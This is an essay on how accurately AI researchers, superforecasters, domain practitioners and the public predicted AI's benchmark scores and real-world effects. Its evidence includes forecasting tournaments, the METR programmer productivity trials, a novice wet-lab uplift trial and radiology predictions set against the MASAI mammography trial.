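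The researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask them to predict something that had already happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the organisers kept every old task on the list, whether or not it had been achieved. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones. Those five were still unmet when the researchers answered, and the researchers' median forecasts put them between four and ten years away.

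Alexander suggests that when asked when AI will reach a milestone, many people choose a number of years that sounds sensible, such as six for something hard but not impossible. They would then say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI reaches the milestone in 2023, the first answer looks much better than the second, though no more thought went into it. The data fit a mild version of this explanation. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart, so some of the success of the 2016 predictions was probably luck.

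The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts by decades. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, researchers gave an even chance by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The format of the answer also mattered. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have an even chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

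The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey, which had moved by only one year since 2016. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether they were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

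### AI specialists against superforecasters

No one outside AI research answered the same questions in these surveys, so the surveys can't show whether AI researchers forecast AI better than other people do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the Olympiad forecasts, allows that comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field, so "domain experts" on the AI questions means AI specialists, not mathematicians, lawyers or other practitioners whose work AI might do.

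Thirty-eight of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI's performance on well-known tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine) | 7.2% | 25% |
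| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these forecasts are scored as answers to four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the AI specialists' is about 0.58. The specialists did better on all four questions but still much worse than a coin flip. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all depended on how quickly language models would improve, and a forecaster who was wrong about that would be wrong on every question.

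The advantage disappears across all 38 questions in the tournament. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Green technology helps to explain this, because superforecasters were closer than the experts on two questions about it. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air that year and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the result was 0.01 million.

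In both fields, specialists expected more progress from their technology than superforecasters did. The specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Four related outcomes are too few to show whether AI specialists understood something about language models that superforecasters missed, or were just optimistic about a field that happened to advance quickly.

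Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the difference between the middle of the group and its bottom 3%. But individual forecasters did worse than two very simple forecasts: that nothing would change, and that the current trend would continue.

The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule of no change would have done very badly on the AI tests. Extrapolating the trend is harder to dismiss. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but even it showed no sign of beating extrapolation. Anyone whose forecast of AI's scores differs from the trend should be able to explain why.

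### Biologists and a virology test

The best record of practitioners forecasting AI's performance in their own field comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

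Both groups seem to have made this mistake because they didn't know how close existing models already were. Inexperience at forecasting can't fully explain it, because the superforecasters made it too. A virologist can tell how much training a person needs to answer a question, but that is a poor guide to whether a model can answer it. If the participants had first seen a current model's answers to a few of the questions, many would probably have chosen an earlier date.

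This is one study of one test, so it can't establish that practitioners in general expect AI to progress more slowly than it does. But the result resembles that of the 2022 survey, in which AI researchers also started by underestimating what AI could already do, and predicted that existing or imminent abilities were years away.

### One year ahead

Forecasters did much better when they looked only a year ahead and knew the latest scores. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

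| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

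Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right. The worst was for Cybench, where the median forecaster expected scores to rise by 27 points and they rose by 47. Epoch AI concluded from the forecasters' reasons that many hadn't extrapolated the trend and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they thought a score that had risen so fast would soon approach the maximum.

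These forecasters came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Of the group, 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They had an easier task than the published researchers of 2022, because they were predicting only one year ahead and could see the current scores. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of whether young enthusiasts forecast AI better than published researchers.

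They were much less accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many of them assumed that revenue would triple at most, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure.

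The forecasters who expected the fastest progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data arrived. For example, they had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but it scored 74.5%. Their error was small compared with that of researchers who thought AI was years away from abilities it already had.

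### The panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions each month. The panel includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It defines "expert" more broadly than the tournament did. The largest group works on AI policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. The experts' specialities made little difference to their answers. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

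Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but AI has already outpaced several of its predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. With so few problems, luck could easily have moved the score ten points in either direction, but luck alone is unlikely to explain reaching 33% about five years early.

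In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the highest result was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

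Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. In his account, superforecasters and the public were the furthest behind, AI experts were somewhat closer, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a reason to find that sceptics were wrong, though he openly reports his own misses.

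He thinks one cause was a mistake about how scores grow. When a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4%, people see a gain of two points and expect a score of 10% to rise next to 12%. If scores are doubling steadily, it will rise to 20%. The doubling has to stop as scores near 100%, but on a hard new test it can continue for several years. Panelists also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics outside benchmarks. The median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

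The superforecasters seem to have learned from these surprises. When the institute repeated an early question about AI's impact on society by 2040, both superforecasters and experts gave higher answers than they had nine months before, but the superforecasters' answers rose about twice as much. The superforecasters now expect a model to manage eight-hour tasks at METR's 80% standard by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. A policymaker who discounted superforecasters because of their 2022 answers would be judging them by views that many have since revised.

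### What did the panel actually say?

Even carefully scored forecasts can mislead people if a summary misstates the question. The organisers asked the institute's expert panel what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for reality. In that scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute at first reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

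The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be slow but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects the whole panel to call it rapid if it is and nobody to if it isn't. Both might write 20%. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

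The institute sensibly chose the odd wording so that the question could be scored by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. But at least one superforecaster misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% is hard to interpret even with the correct label. The error affects only this question, not the benchmark forecasts.

In February 2026 the institute published the panel's answers about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the question, also complained. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it objected that the institute's blog post left out important qualifications in the full report. By July, however, the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled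 human forecasters on its benchmark, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

### What a good record on tests is worth

An official who wants to know what the next model will score on a medical exam should start with the trend in past scores, then ask people who use and test current models what might change it. There is a modest case for consulting AI specialists first, since they were less wrong than superforecasters in 2022. But these studies use "expert" for tournament specialists, researchers who have published a paper at a leading conference, and economists, so a good result for one group is no reason to trust another more. Hardly anyone has asked practitioners other than the biologists to forecast test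 scores, and there is no comparable set of predictions by radiologists or lawyers.

A good record of predicting test scores is also weak evidence that someone's other predictions are right. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on humanity's long-term risks, so their accuracy didn't help to identify whose views on those risks to believe.

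The choice of questions makes the problem worse. Forecasting organisers need outcomes they can score, so they favour tests with clear answers, on which AI has improved fastest. Even RE-Bench, which METR designed to measure progress towards automating AI research, gives the model well-defined problems and quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A forecaster could predict every RE-Bench score correctly and still be wrong about how much time AI saves a research team.

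For the same reason, practitioners who underestimated AI's test scores may still be right about how well it does their work. A translator who was surprised by this year's benchmark results can still notice that a machine translation changes a company's name halfway through an article. If a lawyer predicted in 2022 that AI would fail the bar exam for another decade and now argues that passing it proves nothing, the new claim may well be true, but it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the earlier prediction. An AI researcher who predicted the exam result correctly also needs separate evidence to support a prediction that law firms will need half as many lawyers.

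## Who has predicted AI's effect on real work better?

Scoring a forecast of how much AI helps with real work requires a measurement of that help, preferably from a randomized trial. In two trials from 2025, one with experienced programmers and one with beginners in a biology laboratory, several kinds of expert predicted the result without having seen it. Most of them expected AI to help much more than it did.

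### Programmers on their own projects

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe METR's trial of programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

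The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, across 246 tasks of about two hours each. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using the programmers' own predictions of how long each task would take without AI.

Becker and colleagues also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 AI researchers and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction. The table shows each group's average prediction as the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

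| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 61 | 58 |
| AI researchers | −38% | 62 | 57 |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% | 76 | 43 |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% | 80 | 39 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 | |

Every group's average prediction was wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect. A prediction of no effect would have been off by only 19 points. None of the 54 AI researchers predicted a slowdown, and three-quarters expected AI to cut the time taken by at least 20%. At least one economist predicted a slowdown, of 82%, but the economists' average was no better than the AI researchers'.

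The outsiders may have relied on earlier experiments. Two of these had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, and the outsiders' average predictions were about halfway between. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server that passed automatic checks. A programmer who has spent five years on a project already knows where to look for a bug, so AI has less to add.

The programmers' forecasts were about 14 points closer to the actual result than the outsiders'. Although the programmers were wrong about AI's average effect, their knowledge of the work let them rank tasks by how much AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown was greater on tasks where they expected less help.

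Using AI barely changed the programmers' minds, and they finished the study believing it had saved them 20% of their time. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they lacked feedback, because a programmer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made the work feel faster. If experienced professionals can misjudge their own time by 39 percentage points, surveys asking lawyers or doctors how much time AI saves them are weak evidence that it saves them time.

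### What has changed since early 2025

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 others. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and an estimated 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

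METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task.

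The programmers again seem to have known which tasks suited AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

If the estimate for the returning programmers is right, the 24% time saving they predicted in early 2025 was close to correct within a year. Their forecast was still wrong, because it was about tasks they were about to do. But anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is also applying a figure to the wrong period.

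Later evidence points to larger benefits, though none of it repeats the original comparison:

- **A fixed task.** METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Chance decided whether they used Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5 they needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to give up AI, which avoids the recruitment problem, but the pilot can't show how either group would have done without it.
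- **Self-reports.** METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that they would not otherwise have considered worth the time. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.
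- **Work records.** METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, in January. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. The researcher who made them called them a soft upper bound, and thought the true increase in productivity was substantially lower.

AI companies may be gaining more than the programmers in these studies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic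 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

An accurate forecast of how much time AI saves one programmer could still be a poor forecast of what a company gains. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise as much. When programmers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review each change and sent more changes back for revision.

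### Beginners in a laboratory

The second trial concerned biological skills that could be misused. AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests, and some researchers worried that the models could teach untrained people to do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested this in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

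The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked on five basic tasks, such as measuring tiny amounts of liquid and keeping cells alive, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

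The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the most important tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives median forecasts and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

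| Who predicted | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Success with AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 22 | 2.1 |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters' predictions of success rates were clearly the closest, and the virologists' were far off. The trial's designers predicted the success rate with AI about as badly as the virologists did.

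The groups are small, though, and none of Parry and colleagues' comparisons between them reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The smallest p-value, 0.065, was for the comparison of the virologists' forecast of success with AI to everyone else's. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts to test how much the order depended on individual answers, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest in more than 75% of the samples. The order is therefore probably right, but one trial can't establish that superforecasters are generally better at such forecasts.

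The last column has a different winner, the virologists. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Active Site's main result was a ratio of 0.8, but there were only nine successes in total, so the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A more sensitive analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' implied ratio is closest to that estimate, but the trial doesn't rule out the doubling that the superforecasters expected.

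The trial is therefore much better evidence about who understood beginners than about who understood AI. With four successes among 77 people, the true success rate with AI probably lies between 2% and 13%. That range is well below the virologists' forecast of 40% and slightly below the superforecasters' 16%. AI's contribution is harder to measure when so few people succeed. If the true success rates were 6.6% without AI and 1.4 times that with it, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

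The detailed results show signs of a small benefit. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A better summary than "AI gave no help" is that AI helped less than most experts expected, and the trial was too small to measure how much.

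### Too low on tests, too high in practice

The models available to the beginners included OpenAI's o3, which had matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test years before most biologists and superforecasters expected. Within the same year, similar groups underestimated AI on a biology test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Someone who had learned from the test only that experts underestimate AI would have raised their forecast for the laboratory and made it less accurate.

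The contrast is weaker in programming because forecasters overestimated both how much AI would help the programmers in METR's study and AI's 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified.

The most obvious explanation is that tests leave out physical and unwritten skills, but some of the trouble was with knowledge that can be written down. A model can describe how to keep a sample free of contamination, but a beginner still has to learn the movements. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show those movements. However, the AI group's clearest advantage was in growing cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. AI helped least with choosing the right materials, which depends on knowledge that can be written down, because the models often gave wrong answers.

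Physical skill can't explain the programmers' slowdown. Their unwritten knowledge was about their projects, such as why earlier contributors had built something in an odd way, and they reported that AI did not use it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Tests that run the code also miss many of the faults that lead maintainers to reject it.

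People may also fail to get correct answers that a model could give. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave it a picture of their work. But those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though this is only weak evidence against this explanation because people who are struggling may ask more questions. METR also found no clear improvement as programmers gained their first 30 to 50 hours of experience with Cursor.

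The virologists' biggest mistake was about how beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. Someone who mastered a technique years ago may have forgotten how easy it is to get wrong. But the designers' errors went in both directions, since they also underestimated how many beginners would grow cells without AI. Experts can evidently know a task well and still misjudge how beginners will do at it, and any forecast of uplift depends on that judgment as well as on the AI.

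The models' age is a good reason to expect different results today, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong. The forecasters were predicting how trials would turn out with models from early and mid-2025, and could have taken those models' weaknesses into account.

Part of the error may come from a general tendency to overestimate effects, whatever the subject or the forecaster's profession. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts of research findings on a platform that had hosted 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters expected experimental treatments to have larger effects than they did. Experts in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident people tended to be less accurate. But the average forecast was a good guide to which treatments would have larger effects. METR's programmers similarly ranked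 the tasks well but overestimated the benefit. An official who hears that AI will cut the time for a task by 40% should therefore expect a smaller saving, whoever made the forecast, but can take more seriously an expert's view of which tasks will benefit most.

### How far two trials can carry the pattern

Both trials tested AI in conditions where it might help less than usual. METR's programmers needed little help because they already knew their projects well, while Active Site's beginners may have struggled to use AI because they knew so little. A competent programmer on an unfamiliar project, or a biology student with a year of training, could benefit more. The trials may also be well known partly because their results contradicted the forecasts.

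The trials of legal work found that AI saved time, which shows it can help in practice, but a trial can only be used to compare forecasters if lawyers, AI researchers and others each predict its result beforehand. In medicine, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews trials of software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients and software that supports clinical decisions. Future trials in either profession could collect predictions with little extra effort. For example, a property firm could ask its lawyers and the software's supplier to write down how much time they expect AI to save, then randomly choose which leases the lawyers review with it.

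The trials are expensive. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author on the biology trial writes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which companies released four new leading models. He also thinks such trials might underestimate what AI can do elsewhere, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well and other companies could need months to build tools around it. He thinks policymakers should consider trials alongside other evidence, and that forecasts recorded in advance make the results more useful.

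In November 2026, there was still a gap between AI's test results and its practical work, at least when AI worked alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. But AI is improving at practical work too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects on which the best-performing AI did at least as well as a professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, partly because of better software around the models.

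After learning the results of the biology trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey. Their median prediction was that 7% of the people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The same kinds of forecaster had expected AI's result on the virology test years later than it came, so they may now be overcorrecting. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, which would test their new predictions.

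## Who was right about radiologists?

The trials with programmers and biology students tested predictions about a few months of work, while Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists has had ten years to come true.

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The New Republic also quotes his qualification: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His deadline was therefore 2021, or 2026 at the latest. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating the forecast to The New Yorker.

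The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over reading images, and he was an expert on that. Whether to follow his advice and stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how many scans patients would need and what the law would allow, which Hinton had not studied. Gans recalls that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected, and that he himself found the argument compelling.

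The advice also required looking much further ahead than the prediction did. An American radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college, so a student who entered medical school in 2016 would be finishing about now, with perhaps thirty years of work ahead.

### What radiologists predicted

Eliot Siegel, a University of Maryland radiologist who had also done research on machine learning, was among the most outspoken sceptics. Ridley's *Will AI soon put radiologists out of a job?* reports a 2016 lecture in which Siegel said imaging would probably be the last part of medicine to be taken over by AI. He saw no evidence that software for recognising objects in photographs could do the same with medical scans. For 15 years he had offered to wash the car of anyone whose program could find the adrenal glands as well as a fifth grader could after ten minutes of teaching.

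Other radiologists disagreed with him. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic debated Siegel at that November's meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). According to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), Erickson said AI would probably write reports on mammograms (breast X-rays) and chest X-rays within five years, and on most scans within 15 to 20. Siegel predicted that there would be more radiologists in 20 years and that computers would write only preliminary reports.

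According to Ridley's *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?*, Erickson had shortened his five years to three when they debated again in May 2017. By then a team at the US National Institutes of Health had tried the adrenal challenge. They compared their software's outline of the glands with the correct one using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two outlines. The software scored between about 65% and 80%. Siegel called the work impressive but said a fifth grader would do better. He cited no child's score, so his challenge had no clear pass mark.

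That September, Siegel called the predictions of Hinton and others "absolute nonsense" in *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* (Siegel and Schilling, 2017). He wrote that computers might be "one-tenth or one-billionth of the way there" in recognising what radiologists recognise. He thought even a perfect robot sent back from the future might need 20 years to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. The same month, Hainc, Federau and colleagues made a more moderate prediction in *The Bright, Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Future of Neuroimaging Reading* (2017), that AI would take over tedious detection work but not replace radiologists.

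Curtis Langlotz of Stanford coined a slogan popular in the profession: "Radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." In *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019), he accepted that AI was getting good at common conditions. But one catalogue of radiology has nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and findings, and he doubted that AI could recognise the rare ones. He also doubted that tools tested at a few hospitals would work everywhere. He disclosed stock options in several AI companies, so he had an interest in selling AI to radiologists as well as in defending their profession.

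In *An international survey on AI in radiology*, published in 2021, 3% of the radiologists and trainees who answered expected AI to replace radiologists completely, and 47% expected partial replacement. Advanced knowledge of AI was associated with roughly four times the odds of expecting partial replacement.

Experience with older software had made radiologists wary. In the 1990s companies began selling programs that circled suspicious spots on mammograms, and by 2010 American clinicians used them for about 74% of mammograms, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid $7 extra. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes a study of 43 clinics. Those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Radiologists were right to conclude that new tools need testing in ordinary clinics, but the failure of those programs was much weaker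 evidence about deep learning, which works differently.

### How well AI reads scans now

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or reading with AI. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University, which ran the trial, says the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

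*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the trial's final analysis. The figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), which summarizes the trial's three reports. Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
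| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows give the sensitivity, since 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5%. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial gave good evidence that AI did not make them much more common. It did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

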